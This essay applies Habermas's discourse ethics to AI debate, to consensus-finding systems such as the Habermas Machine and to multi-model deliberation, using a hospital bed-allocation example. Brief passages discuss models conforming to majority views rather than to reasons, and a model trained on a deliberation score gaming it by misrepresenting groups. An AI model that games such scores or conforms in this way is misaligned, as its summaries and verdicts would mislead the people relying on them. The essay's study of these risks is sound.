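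In his introduction to Habermas's *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1990), Thomas McCarthy stresses that participants in a moral discourse have to put themselves in one another's place. In a debate, the attacker argues against the rule until the end, the defender argues for it, and the judge chooses between them. If the defender wins, nobody who opposed the rule has come to accept it.

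Changing the reward would not fix this. Even if the attacker were free to concede and did so for excellent reasons, the hospital would have a concession from an AI model that will never wait for a bed, and the patients would be no closer to agreement. Some AI systems aim at acceptance more directly by rewarding statements that people with different views endorse, but they too depend on real people to endorse those statements.

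The hospital can still use the contest to prepare a discussion among the people affected. It could give patients and staff the reasons that survived, the unanswered objections and any repairs to the rule, but withhold which side won until they have talked. Patients and staff can concede a point without losing anything, and they have to live with the result. They may not all agree, but Rehg points out that Habermas's idea of mutual understanding can include agreeing to accept some reasonable disagreement. The discussion could therefore also succeed if the participants adopted a rule for a year and set a date to reconsider it.

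If the hospital announces only the verdict, a lung patient learns that a judge preferred the case for making her wait. If it also gives her the reasons, she may come to accept the rule. If she still objects, the hospital has to answer her objection, and telling her that her side lost does not answer it.

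## The comparison with court trials

In a lawsuit, each side's lawyer argues to win the judge's decision rather than to persuade the other side, and the loser may never accept that the judgment was right. Most people still think a fair trial can produce a decision the loser ought to respect. A supporter of AI debate can reasonably ask why partisan debaters should be any worse than partisan lawyers.

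### How Habermas changed his mind

Habermas seems to have initially classed court proceedings as strategic action. Suppose a patient sues the hospital for giving the last bed to someone else. The hospital's lawyer picks witnesses who will help his client and argues the hospital's case even if he privately thinks the patient should win. On this view, a trial is closer to a negotiation than to a discourse.

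Habermas had apparently changed his view by the time of *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1984; German original 1981). The new view came from Robert Alexy, whose special-case thesis holds that legal argument is a special case of practical discourse, meaning argument about what people ought to do. Thomas McCarthy, the book's translator, explains in his introduction that the legal system, like science, gives a society a lasting way to examine disputed claims by argument.

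Dutra (2006), in *A Teoria Discursiva da Aplicação do Direito*, explains that legal argument is a special case because the law already exists, the court has limited time, and the state will enforce the decision. In other respects a court argues as other people do, because it deals with what is required, allowed or forbidden and claims to get the answer right. Alexy's example is a judge who announces, "I sentence the accused to death, which is wrong." Nobody would take this for a proper judgment, because the second half withdraws the first half's claim to be right. Alexy still defends the thesis in *The Special Case Thesis and the Dual Nature of Law* (2018), arguing that law needs statutes, precedents and accepted doctrine to be certain, but that these are not enough.

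In *Between Facts and Norms*, Habermas rejected the thesis without returning to his first view. He pointed out that parties to a lawsuit have no duty to look for the truth together. He also thought Alexy had not shown that the rules of court procedure simply adapt the general rules of moral argument to existing law.

Another objection is that many statutes contain bargains. A formula for hospital funding, for instance, may be whatever several regions were willing to settle for. If a court's decision is a piece of moral argument, it can be fully correct only if the statute it applies is morally sound too. Every judgment under a statute that contains bargains would then be open to doubt, and Habermas thought this put the whole idea of a correct legal decision at risk.

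Alexy replied that what he calls practical discourse covers a community's values and the choice of efficient means as well as moral argument. A real difference remains, according to Dutra, although this reply brings the two positions so close that the dispute can look verbal. Habermas thinks that moral arguments change their character once a legislature has turned them into law, and that a judge who ignores this starts to do the legislature's job. Who is right hardly matters for a comparison with AI debate, because both men describe a court that starts from law somebody else has made.

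### Partisan lawyers and an impartial judge

Habermas answered his own objection about self-interested parties by arguing that, whatever their motives, they supply contributions that the judge can use to reach an impartial decision. In the patient's lawsuit, the hospital's lawyer submits her oxygen readings to make her look less ill, and her own lawyer responds with a study of how badly the device reads dark skin to show that she may have been more ill than the readings suggest. The judge can weigh both as reasons regardless of why the lawyers submitted them. This makes the court a discursive institution even though the people arguing in it are not trying to agree.

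Habermas describes the parties to a trial as acting strategically when evidence is taken, rather than searching for the truth together. The rules of procedure organise their strategic moves so that, with luck, every relevant fact comes up. These rules set deadlines, give both sides equal rights and define the dispute, but they do not determine which argument the judge should find better. Their purpose is to let the arguments run their course without interference.

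The comparison with court trials is the best defence of AI debate that Habermas's work offers. A zero-sum reward keeps a debater arguing after its own assessment has changed, but the reward need not be more harmful than a lawyer's fee if the procedure around the debate is good enough.

The legal scholar Ulfrid Neumann objected that Habermas's defence turns the parties into sources of information. If only the judge reasons about what is right, then the judge is the only participant in the discourse, which makes it a monologue. Alexy answered that a judge who wants to decide correctly has to hear every relevant aspect from both sides. Her arguments also have to convince other judges, who may review the decision.

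Alexy's answer works for courts only because their decisions can be reviewed. The judge in the basic form of AI debate hears both sides and names a winner. She doesn't have to convince anybody, so Neumann's objection applies fully to her.

A more capable judge would not remove the problem. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined an ideal judge called Hercules, who has superhuman abilities and works out how all the principles of a legal system fit together. Frank Michelman complained that Hercules talks to nobody except through books, and that no single person can be the whole community. Habermas took up the complaint and wanted a procedure of argument to do what Dworkin had assigned to one judge's exceptional mind. A developer who hopes to make moral verdicts trustworthy by training a more capable AI judge is, in effect, relying on a judge like Hercules.

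### Features of a trial that a debate could adopt

AI debate could easily have rules of evidence. Many courts restrict hearsay, a report of what someone said outside the courtroom, because nobody can question the person who said it. Almost everything a debater writes about patients is hearsay in this sense. The hospital could require a source for each report and let the patients it describes comment.

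Another court rule that would be risky to copy is the Latin maxim that what is not in the record is not in the world. Under this rule, judges can't consider anything outside the record, which protects each party from losing to evidence it never saw. In a lawsuit between a patient and a hospital, both can put whatever they need on the record. In a debate on the bed rule, if neither debater mentions ventilator users, a judge who follows the maxim has to decide as though there were none.

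A reasoned and published judgment is also achievable. Dutra notes that Brazil's constitution makes a judgment void if the court gives no reasons, and the code of civil procedure he describes left the judge free to weigh the evidence as long as she stated what convinced her. A hospital could apply the same rules to a verdict on its bed rule. People outside the case can criticise the reasons only if they are published. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas counts courts, with parliaments, in the formal part of the political public sphere, and thinks their legitimacy depends on the right kind of feedback from the unregulated discussion outside.

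However, this applies only when somebody holds a debate on a particular question. Developers who train a model on thousands of verdicts will not publish a considered judgment for each.

AI debate could allow appeals, and they would take far less time and money than appeals in court. A hospital could run a new debate before a new judge the same afternoon. The hospital would have to decide who may appeal, since a debater has nothing at stake once the debate is over. Anyone the norm affects should probably have that right.

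A harder problem is deciding what the second judge should check. An appeal court can ask whether the first court misread the statute, or whether its reading conflicts with that of other courts. In a debate about whether a moral norm is right, there is no statute to compare the verdict with. The second judge can catch factual mistakes and unanswered arguments, but otherwise she can only offer another opinion.

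AI debaters cannot themselves be affected parties. A patient who sues will live with the result, and this gives her rights over the case. She can accept a settlement, drop a claim she no longer believes in, or dismiss her lawyer. An AI debate can come closest to this by giving the debaters clients. A group of lung patients could instruct one debater, read its drafts, and tell it to stop using an argument that misrepresents them. The debater would then be an advocate in something like the legal sense, although a group that cannot organise would still have no advocate.

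Advocates have duties to the court as well as to their clients. A lawyer may keep his doubts to himself, but he may not lie to the judge, and in many countries prosecutors must hand over evidence that helps the defence. A developer could impose some of these duties on AI debaters by instructing them to disclose what they find and by penalising false quotations in training. But a lawyer who lies risks his career and can be held personally to account. A debater can't be, so the developer or the hospital would have to answer for its conduct.

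### Applying a norm and justifying one

It seems that a careful hospital could reduce the differences discussed so far, but not the one that comes from the law a court applies. Günther's distinction between justifying a norm and applying it explains why.

Suppose the regional health authority has held a public consultation and adopted the bed rule, along with a second rule that gives priority to patients who are getting worse quickly. One bed is free. Mr Silva has chronic lung disease and a reading of 86%, which is close to his usual 88%. Ms Costa's reading is 91%, but this morning it was 98%. Deciding which rule fits is a task of application, and it depends on a full description of these two patients. Everyone else's interests are less central here, because the authority ought to have considered them when it adopted the rules.

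Now suppose that no authority has adopted a rule, and the hospital asks whether patients with the lowest readings should get beds first. This is a task of justification. Mr Silva and Ms Costa matter no more than anyone else who may need a bed, and the question is whether all of them could accept the consequences of everyone following this rule.

A norm that already accounted for every possible case would not need a separate step of application. Günther calls this a perfect norm and points out that finding one would take unlimited time and knowledge. People who justify a norm therefore consider only what typical cases have in common and leave the rest to whoever applies it.

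In *The Rationality of Legal Discourse in Habermas's Discourse Theory* (Feteris, 2003), Feteris describes four ways in which law restricts moral argument:

- It ties the argument to the law in force.
- It limits the subjects that people may raise and says who has to prove what.
- It decides who may take part and in which role.
- It sets time limits.

An AI debate on a moral norm also has a fixed question, fixed roles and a fixed number of turns. It lacks only a trial's tie to existing law.

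That tie makes the other restrictions tolerable. Günther argues that a court can decide under a deadline, with only a few people present, and still be a place of genuine argument because it takes the validity of its norms for granted. If it had to justify those norms under the same restrictions, its proceedings would no longer be discursive at all. A debate on whether the bed rule is right is in this position, because it has to justify a norm, as a legislature does, under a court's limits on time and speakers.

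The hospital also cannot supply the missing law in advance. If people have already justified the bed rule in a free and open process, no debate is needed to justify it. If they have only enacted it, the rule is legally binding, but a parliament's vote does not make it morally right. Prior legislation is therefore the one feature of a trial that a debate about whether a norm is right cannot have.

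Some courts do judge norms. A constitutional court, for example, may strike down a statute. But it judges the statute against a constitution, which is itself a norm that others have adopted, so it can find the two incompatible without having to decide whether everyone affected could accept the statute.

This suggests a useful way to narrow some debates. The hospital could ask whether the bed rule treats patients with dark skin less favourably, as anti-discrimination law defines those words, instead of whether the rule is right. Two debaters and a judge are well suited to that question, since the law supplies the standard and the oximeters' error can be measured. The hospital would learn less from the verdict than from an answer to the broader question, because a rule can be lawful and still be unfair to lung patients, but this kind of debate can at least answer the narrower one.

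The two tasks overlap somewhat. Habermas admired Günther's distinction but thought he drew it too strictly. A judge who has to choose between conflicting norms cannot take each as given, because she has to work out how they fit together as a system. If the whole system can change with every case, people lose the certainty they want from law. Experience with cases can also discredit a norm. If staff at the hospital find every week that the lowest reading belongs to someone who is no sicker than usual, they should stop looking for exceptions and reconsider the rule itself.

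### When trials fail by their own standards

The comparison may make AI debate look better than it is, since many trials are poor. A large company can outspend a tenant, confident witnesses misremember, and courts have convicted innocent people after following every rule. In the United States, most criminal convictions come from guilty pleas, so no trial tests the evidence in those cases. If partisan argument fails this often after centuries of practice, developers should hesitate before copying it.

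In Feteris's account, Habermas concedes that judges often justify their decisions badly, that many citizens take no part in politics, and that laws often rest on compromises. But he replies that people who complain of such things are appealing to the idea that a court should be impartial. The tenant who says the company bought a better lawyer is objecting that this trial was less fair than it was supposed to be, not rejecting trials in general. Her complaint also suggests reforms, such as legal aid.

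This is a good defence of the standard, but it gives little evidence that trials have worked well, and it doesn't show that a procedure deserves trust because it looks like a trial. Trust in AI debate has to rest on its own results, and here it has two advantages over trials. Its debaters can be equally skilled, whereas the tenant's lawyer and the company's seldom are. A hospital can also run the same debate fifty times with different judges and see how often the result changes, which no court could do with a murder case.

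Another advantage of courts is that people who lose have strong reasons to complain, and some of the rules of procedure exist because earlier losers did so successfully. A patient who never learns that an AI debate put her lower on the list can't tell anyone what was wrong with the debate. To gain the same advantage, the hospital would have to tell her about it and give her a way to object.

### Legal safeguards that a debate could copy

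According to Feteris, Habermas thinks four things secure impartiality in a courtroom: a neutral judge, the duty to hear both sides, rules on the burden of proof, and the judge's obligation to give reasons. The basic design of AI debate already lets both sides be heard, and a hospital can find a neutral judge with some effort. The burden of proof gets too little attention.

A judge who picks the better side will adopt the bed rule if she thinks it even slightly more likely to be valid than not. Criminal courts ask for much more before they convict, because they regard punishing an innocent person as far worse than letting a guilty one go. Suppose the hospital thinks that adopting an unfair rule would be ten times as bad as rejecting a fair one. If *p* is the probability that the rule is valid, it should adopt the rule only if

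10 × (1 − *p*) < 1 × *p*,

which means that *p* must be above 10/11, or about 91%.

In the earlier Bayes's theorem calculation, a win for the defending side raised the probability from 50% to 80%, which is not enough. A second win would raise it to about 94%, but only if the second debate's errors were independent of the first's. A new judge reading the old transcript would probably repeat some of the same mistakes. Under discourse ethics, the norm's defender bears the burden of proof in any case, since whoever proposes a norm claims that everybody could accept it.

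A hospital that debates its bed rule could copy these safeguards from the courts:

1. **Settle the points in dispute first.** The Brazilian code that Dutra describes had the judge list the disputed points and the evidence they required before the main hearing. Patients' groups should see the hospital's list and be able to add to it.
2. **Decide the facts before the norm.** Courts establish what happened and only then assess it under the law. One judge could settle how far the oximeters misread, and another could decide about the rule on that basis. A judge who already likes the rule would then find it harder to adjust the facts to suit it.
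3. **Make both debaters disclose what they find.** Each should hand over any evidence that helps the other side, and the hospital should release its own records to both.
4. **State the burden of proof in advance.** The judge should know how sure she has to be, and which side loses if she is less sure than that.
5. **Require reasons that answer the loser.** The judgment should state the losing side's best argument and explain why it failed. If it does not, the verdict should be void, as it would be in a Brazilian court that gave no reasons.
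6. **Let the people affected appeal.** They should have a fixed period after publication, a new judge, and the right to add evidence that neither debater mentioned. The hospital should not apply the rule until that period is over, unless patients would be in danger without any rule at all.

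## AI systems built to find agreement

Trials and AI debates end with a decision for one side, even if the other side doesn't accept it. Developers have also built AI systems to write a text that all sides can endorse. The best known is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after Habermas because he proposed that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. If a hospital used the machine for the bed rule, it would write a statement from the opinions of patients, relatives and staff, who could then criticise the statement.

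### How the Habermas Machine works

The system combines two language models. One drafts statements. The other, a reward model, predicts how much a particular person would agree with a draft, based on what that person has written. Groups of about five people go through these steps, which take about fifteen minutes per question:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion, usually with a reason for it.
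2. The drafting model writes sixteen candidate statements for the group.
3. The reward model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 to produce several winners.
4. The participants rank these winners themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
5. Each person privately criticises the chosen statement.
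6. The system writes revised statements that take account of the critiques, and the participants rank those too.
7. The participants say whether they prefer the best revised statement or the best original one.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats each of the others wins. Suppose five people consider three norms for allocating hospital beds. Two of the five have dark skin, so the hospital's oximeters read too high for them.

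| Participants | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people with lighter skin | Lowest reading | Largest fall from usual level | Lottery |
| Two people with dark skin | Largest fall from usual level | Lottery | Lowest reading |

"Lowest reading" wins by beating each alternative three votes to two, although two people have good reason to reject it. Under Habermas's universalization principle (U), their refusal would be enough to defeat the norm. A rule that judged each statement by the lowest rank any reader gave it would choose "largest fall", which nobody ranks last.

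The designers can change the voting rule. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the system could count only the participant who disagreed most. A hospital that cares about (U) should prefer a rule like this, though it would give people a reason to exaggerate how much they dislike a statement.

### What the experiments found

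The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, who considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each as mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were about a fifth longer, but they still received stronger endorsement when the researchers controlled for length. The machine's lead over these amateurs was modest, and an experienced mediator might have done better.

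The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the share of a group on the minority side of an issue from the share on the majority side. A group split four to one, for example, scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average over the sessions with the machine. In one set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their groups became no less divided. These participants did not discuss the opinions, although the paper's summary calls this a direct exchange of views. The experiment therefore doesn't compare the machine with the kind of conversation Habermas had in mind. Human mediators also seem to have brought their groups closer together in the rounds they won, so the increased agreement may be due more to private mediation than to AI.

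The machine's statements reflected minority views as well as the majority's. In divided groups, 29% of members on average held the minority view. The researchers estimated from the wording that the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, and the revised statements 0.36. However, participants' own views shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The system also mediated an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the British population. On five of the nine questions, there was some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no experts, so participants could draw only on their own knowledge and the machine's statements.

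All these results come from 2023, and the system used Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. A current model would surely write better statements, but it might not predict people's preferences better, because the small reward model, trained for this one task, did better than the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Tessler and colleagues discussed the system's uses and risks in 2026 but did not report a new trial.

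People may also be reluctant to take part. Sharoff describes a survey in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They had not seen what such a system writes. Still, a hospital that invited its patients to use one might hear mostly from those who like AI.

### The machine and the rules of discourse

The Habermas Machine does much better than AI debate on inclusion, because the people a norm affects can take part themselves. Tessler and colleagues tested it only on groups of up to five, but they think a newer model could read a thousand opinions at once. For larger numbers, they suggest dividing people into small groups, finding common ground in each, and then combining the groups' statements. A thousand residents, for example, would form a hundred groups of ten, and those groups would form ten clusters.

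This could lose objections that many people share. Suppose 50 of the thousand use ventilators at home and sit at 50 different tables. If each table's statement leaves out the ventilator user's objection, it won't reach the next level, even though 50 people raised it. The hospital could avoid this by also seating the ventilator users together, so that one statement has to represent them.

Participants' time also limits how many people can take part. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that a machine can read thousands of opinions, but people still have to write them, read the results and come back for the next round. The paper proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but the representatives would have the same weakness as AI advocates, which may misdescribe a patient's interests when she is not there to correct them.

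Participants have only some of the rights to speak. Anyone can propose a third norm, such as a blood test, which a debate between two fixed answers would exclude. Patients can express their needs in their own words, although the machine then rewrites them. But participants had no say in the agenda. Palomo Hernández notes in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that a language model generated the questions from a set of examples and that the researchers removed questions likely to cause offence.

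The right to question others is weakened most, because participants address the machine instead of one another. Suppose a nurse writes that ventilator users rarely mind waiting. A ventilator user who read this would tell the nurse it was wrong, but she sees only the group statement, which may soften or omit the remark. The nurse may go on believing it because nobody has contradicted her.

But privacy has advantages. A patient who cannot bring herself to criticise her doctors to their faces may be able to write to a machine, and participants in the 2024 experiments almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Privacy also makes insincerity easier. In a meeting, others could ask a surgeon why he calls every proposal but his own intolerable. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system assumes people report their preferences honestly, and that some may learn to manipulate it.

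From Habermas's point of view, the most serious problem is that predicted endorsement can take the place of reasons. The reward model predicts whether a patient will agree with a statement, not whether she has good reason to. If most of a group wrongly believes that the hospital across town has free beds, a statement that relies on those beds may score very well, because the machine does not check facts. Participants do rate the quality of the arguments, and the designers used such ratings in training, but nobody has the job of finding out whether a popular reason is false, as an opposing debater does in a debate.

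### Whether agreement should be the goal

Alessandro Volpe (2025) questions what kind of agreement a machine like this produces. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026), Volpe argues that Habermas treated consensus as a precondition of discourse and never held that people should organise deliberation to produce it. People who argue about the bed rule have to assume that they could in principle convince one another, or giving reasons would be pointless. It does not follow that the meeting's chair should look for whatever wording most of them will sign.

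This objection seems right, and it applies to any system trained to maximise endorsement. Nearly everyone would sign "The hospital should allocate beds fairly and with compassion", but a doctor could not use it to decide which patient to admit. Tessler and colleagues also warn that aiming for endorsement in large groups might lead to short, bland statements.

They defend the system as a search for common ground, meaning propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily holding them as deep beliefs. A group statement can record a disagreement, such as one where everyone wants a blood test but patients and doctors differ over who should wait for it. People may also endorse a statement they partly disagree with because they think the process was fair.

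This answers the charge that the machine forces people to agree, but it also means a hospital can claim less for the result. Habermas's discourse principle, (D), requires that people agree to the norm itself, and a patient who endorses the statement as a fair summary of the discussion has not yet accepted the bed rule. Two people may also endorse the same sentence for opposite reasons, which would make it a compromise at best. The hospital could check for this by asking everyone to explain in a sentence or two why they endorsed the statement.

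Palomo Hernández (2025) makes the broader criticism that the design overemphasises agreement and confines people to the private, individual tasks of writing opinions and evaluating the machine's texts. This matters because Habermas expects people to change one another's minds by answering one another. The *Communications of the ACM* blog post *Computation and Deliberation* likewise argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in deliberation.

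A supporter of the machine could reply that real discussion is slow, and that people who take no part in it may be harmed by the delay. Tessler and colleagues give the example of kidney transplants in the United States, where the old rule took account of time on the waiting list and the extra years of life a recipient could expect. Patients and others objected that it might be unfair to the elderly and overlooked medical urgency. A new formula with ten factors won wide praise from doctors and patients, but the process took twenty years and many rounds of public consultation. A hospital short of beds this winter cannot wait that long, and a quick, imperfect way of consulting patients is better than none.

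AI can also be used in ways that leave the conversation to people. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tested an assistant that suggested better wording to people during divisive online conversations about politics. Users could accept, change or ignore each suggestion. When one person had the assistant, the partner rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither person's policy position changed, so the assistant produced no convergence, but being willing to hear opponents prepares people for discourse better than merely signing the same text does.

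### Discussions among AI models

A hospital could also let AI models discuss the bed rule among themselves. Zohny (2025) tried this in *Simulating Ethics* with a similar case, in which 58 patients need ventilators within 72 hours but only 32 are available. OpenAI's o3 model played all six members of a panel, including a nurse, a consequentialist and a disability-rights advocate. They made opening statements, replied to one another, and voted by secret ballot on four possible rules. In a second debate, a Kantian philosopher and a legal adviser replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist.

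Both panels chose the same rule, which ranks patients by their chances of survival and uses a weighted lottery to break ties for the last ventilator. Their reasons differed, with the second panel paying more attention to legal risk, public trust and moral injury (the harm people suffer when they have to act against their conscience). The four members who sat on both panels also changed their final positions.

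Zohny concludes that the choice of perspectives can materially change the outcome of such a debate. This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it, because the winning rule stayed the same and each panel met only once. A language model's answers vary from one run to the next, so the four members might have voted differently even in a second debate with the original panel. Panels like these can still help a hospital list arguments it has overlooked, but the hospital should not count the votes as support from six kinds of people, since one model cast them all.

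In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (2025), Sachdeva and van Nuenen had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash decide who was to blame in 1,000 everyday conflicts from an online forum. The models could revise their verdicts after seeing one another's answers. When they answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most about 3% of cases, while the other two did so in 28% to 41%. When they answered in turn, GPT-4.1 and Gemini tended to follow the earlier speakers, and Claude did so much less.

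GPT-4.1 therefore seemed unwilling to change its view in one format and willing in the other. How often a model revises its view depends partly on the order of speaking, so the revision rate does not show whether the model is open to reasons or has firm convictions. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, many AI judges likewise gave up their view once the researchers required a consensus.

*On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that chatbots are not communicative agents in Habermas's sense, because they adapt to what users write without reflecting on the norms they act on and changing course as a result. On this view, a model is never really convinced, and every revision it makes is a kind of conformity. Developers can still usefully distinguish a model that responds to the content of an argument from one that responds to how many others disagree with the model.

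To do so, the developer could show a model the other models' arguments without revealing how many models support each verdict. A separate run would show it only the numbers. If the numbers alone make the model change its verdict about as often as the arguments alone do, it is mostly conforming. A third run could include a fluent argument with an obvious flaw, to check that the model doesn't change its verdict in response to any objection at all.

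Even a revision that passes these tests may not last. If a patient convinces a doctor at a meeting, the doctor will probably still hold the new view the next day. But a model asked the same question in a new conversation, without the earlier arguments, will usually give its original verdict again. Because the discussion doesn't change the model, the hospital should keep and examine the transcript, which records the revision.

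### Aligning AI by discourse

Some researchers propose applying Habermas's ideas to the design of AI. *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics into AI* mentions a proposal by Xivuri and Twinomurinzi to use his theory of communicative action to review the fairness of algorithms before and after their release. According to the article, the people affected are ultimately the ones entitled to present their interests. In 2023, Anthropic took a practical step in this direction by asking a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and evaluate principles for an AI model. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic used the principles to train a research model and later used one of them for a model it released.

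Habermas's ideal can serve as a basis for criticism, as it did with the coffee houses, even if nobody can implement it for a widely used model, which affects far more people than could ever discuss it.

The objection is stronger when a developer turns the conditions into a score and trains a model to maximise it. No list of the conditions is complete. A critic can add a missing condition when she notices the gap, but training rewards whatever raises the score. A model might learn to give every group equal space in a summary that misrepresents them all. Habermas's conditions are therefore more useful for reviewing a model's conduct than for training it.

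### Choosing a contest, mediation or both

A contest is better when the hospital needs to find out what is wrong with a proposal. It suits questions about survival rates, the oximeters' errors or a rule's hidden drawbacks, particularly if the people who wrote the rule would rather not look for them. Mediation is better when people know the main facts and need a text they can work with, such as a list of what they agree on and what they still dispute.

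For a norm as serious as the bed rule, the hospital should combine the two.

1. **Ask for proposals.** Patients, relatives and staff say which norms they want the hospital to consider and what they fear from each.
2. **Debate them.** AI debaters attack and defend each serious proposal, and independent people check the facts. The hospital drops reasons that rest on false claims and keeps a list of objections that nobody has answered.
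3. **Draft a statement.** The people affected read the remaining reasons and the objections, but not the verdicts. They write their opinions, and an AI mediator drafts a statement that names the conflicts it has not resolved.
4. **Test the draft.** A debater looks for people whose views the draft leaves out or distorts. Tessler and colleagues themselves suggest debate as a way to supervise a mediator that summarises more opinions than a person can check.
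5. **Meet.** The participants discuss the draft with one another, in small groups if there are many of them. Each then states privately whether he or she can accept the norm, and why.

For the fourth step, Zaghouani proposes letting participants challenge any clause that misrepresents them, with extra challenges for people from smaller groups. He also suggests removing one person's contribution and regenerating the statement. If removing the ventilator users' letters doesn't change the text, the mediator probably did not use them, even if the statement mentions their concerns respectfully.

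The hospital should announce in advance how much power the discussion will have. Ovadya and colleagues distinguish three kinds of process: those that only inform an authority, those whose decisions take effect unless the authority uses a predefined veto, and those whose decisions are binding. They warn against giving binding power to a process that leaves people uninformed or represents them badly. A hospital trying this for the first time could reasonably keep a veto, provided it has to publish its reasons for using it.

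If a ventilator user still refuses to accept the norm at the end, the hospital should hold a new debate on her objection and take the arguments back to the group, rather than ask the mediator for wording vague enough for her to sign.

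## A worked assessment of one debate

Even with a good rule for allocating intensive-care beds, a hospital may find that two patients have equally strong medical claims to its last bed. Suppose it therefore has AI models debate the norm that hospitals may favour patients with dependent children when these beds run short. The hospital, debates, judges, readers and results described here are all fictional.

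This question has arisen in practice. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Questions of Life and Death*, a Washington state committee that chose patients for dialysis listed marital status and number of children among the factors it would weigh. All the candidates were medically suitable and would soon die without treatment. In *Ethical Guidance for Hard Decisions*, Aquino, Rogers and colleagues (2021) compared 21 guidelines from 13 countries for allocating intensive care during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five included caring responsibilities as a criterion and seven ruled out social criteria, including three that did both.

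### The debates

The hospital assigns one copy of a model to defend the norm and another copy to attack it. The copies take turns, with three statements each, and their reward is zero-sum. One person judges each debate and receives the same fee whatever the verdict. The hospital runs 40 debates, each with a new judge, so that no earlier debate influences the judge. For the same reason, Carro and colleagues had each participant read only one debate.

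The defender speaks first in 20 debates and second in the other 20. The hospital can't save work by swapping the speakers' turns in finished transcripts. As Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, the second speaker's statements would make no sense before the ones they answer.

In one debate, the attacker opens with "A childless patient has as much to lose as a parent, because each has one life." The defender answers, "A bed that saves a mother also protects the children who depend on her." The attacker says that if two patients have an equal chance of survival, the hospital should draw lots. The defender replies that doctors would use the norm only to break such ties. The defender ends its last statement by asking, "Would you tell a six-year-old that her father died because he lost a lottery?" The attacker could answer that the childless patient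 may have a mother who would also need an explanation, but it has no turns left.

People have made similar arguments in real consultations. *Public voices on tie-breaking criteria and underlying values in COVID-19 triage protocols* (Calderon Ramirez, Farmer and Bouthillier, 2023) reviewed 20 such consultations. Participants who opposed priority for parents and carers argued that lives have equal value, or that patients without dependants should have an equal chance. Among kidney patients interviewed for *Patient preferences for the allocation of deceased donor kidneys for transplantation*, some wanted priority for people with young children, and others thought this was unjustified discrimination.

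### What 70% hides

The defender wins 28 of the 40 debates, or 70%. If every judge had tossed a coin, a result this one-sided would occur less than 2% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

But the defender won only 11 of 20 debates (55%) when it spoke first, and 17 of 20 (85%) when it spoke second. A hospital that ran a single debate could expect the norm to win if the defender spoke second, but the odds would be only slightly better than even if the defender spoke first. The overall 70% also depends on the hospital having used both orders equally. If the defender had spoken second in 30 of the 40 debates, it would have won about 78% of them overall at the same rates.

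The gap suggests that speaking last gives a large advantage, as it did in the experiments on assigned sides, but the evidence is weak because there were so few debates. If the order made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 8% of the time. Carro and colleagues had 290 debates for each pair of models. If the hospital ran another 40 debates and the percentages stayed the same, that probability would fall below 1%.

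The overall figure also combines votes for what may be two different norms. In some debates but not others, the defender said that doctors would use the norm only to break ties. The hospital's wording doesn't mention ties, so a parent could get a bed ahead of a childless patient with a better chance of survival. A judge who approved the tie-breaker might have rejected the norm as the hospital worded it.

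Nobody asked the judges whether they had children. If most parents voted for the norm and most of the other judges voted against it, the 70% would mainly reflect how many parents the hospital had recruited.

Finally, the same model argued both sides of every debate. Running more debates would make the percentage more precise, but an objection that the model tends to miss might still never come up.

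### Six readers from affected groups

The hospital then asks six people from groups the norm would affect differently to read several of the transcripts. It doesn't tell them who won. Four accept the norm: a father of two young children, a grandmother, an intensive-care nurse, and a childless man of thirty whose mother died when he was eight.

The first person to reject the norm is a woman who looks after her adult brother, who can't live alone and has nobody else. The norm would count a healthy seventeen-year-old as a reason to save a parent, but not her brother as a reason to save her. The second is a childless man who is paralysed from the waist down. He fears that doctors who get used to considering a patient's role in the family will also start to consider how useful or burdensome the patient seems. Neither debater raised either objection.

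The sister's objection is difficult for the defender to answer because it follows from the defender's own argument. If a bed should go to a mother because others depend on her, it is hard to see why the dependants' age should matter. Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022), in *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, asked 505 people in the United Kingdom about patients with several dependants, whether young children or elderly relatives in need of care. Of these, 57% thought that having dependants should count in a patient's favour, and 41% thought it should make no difference. Because the question covered both kinds of dependant, even the majority was not endorsing a norm limited to children.

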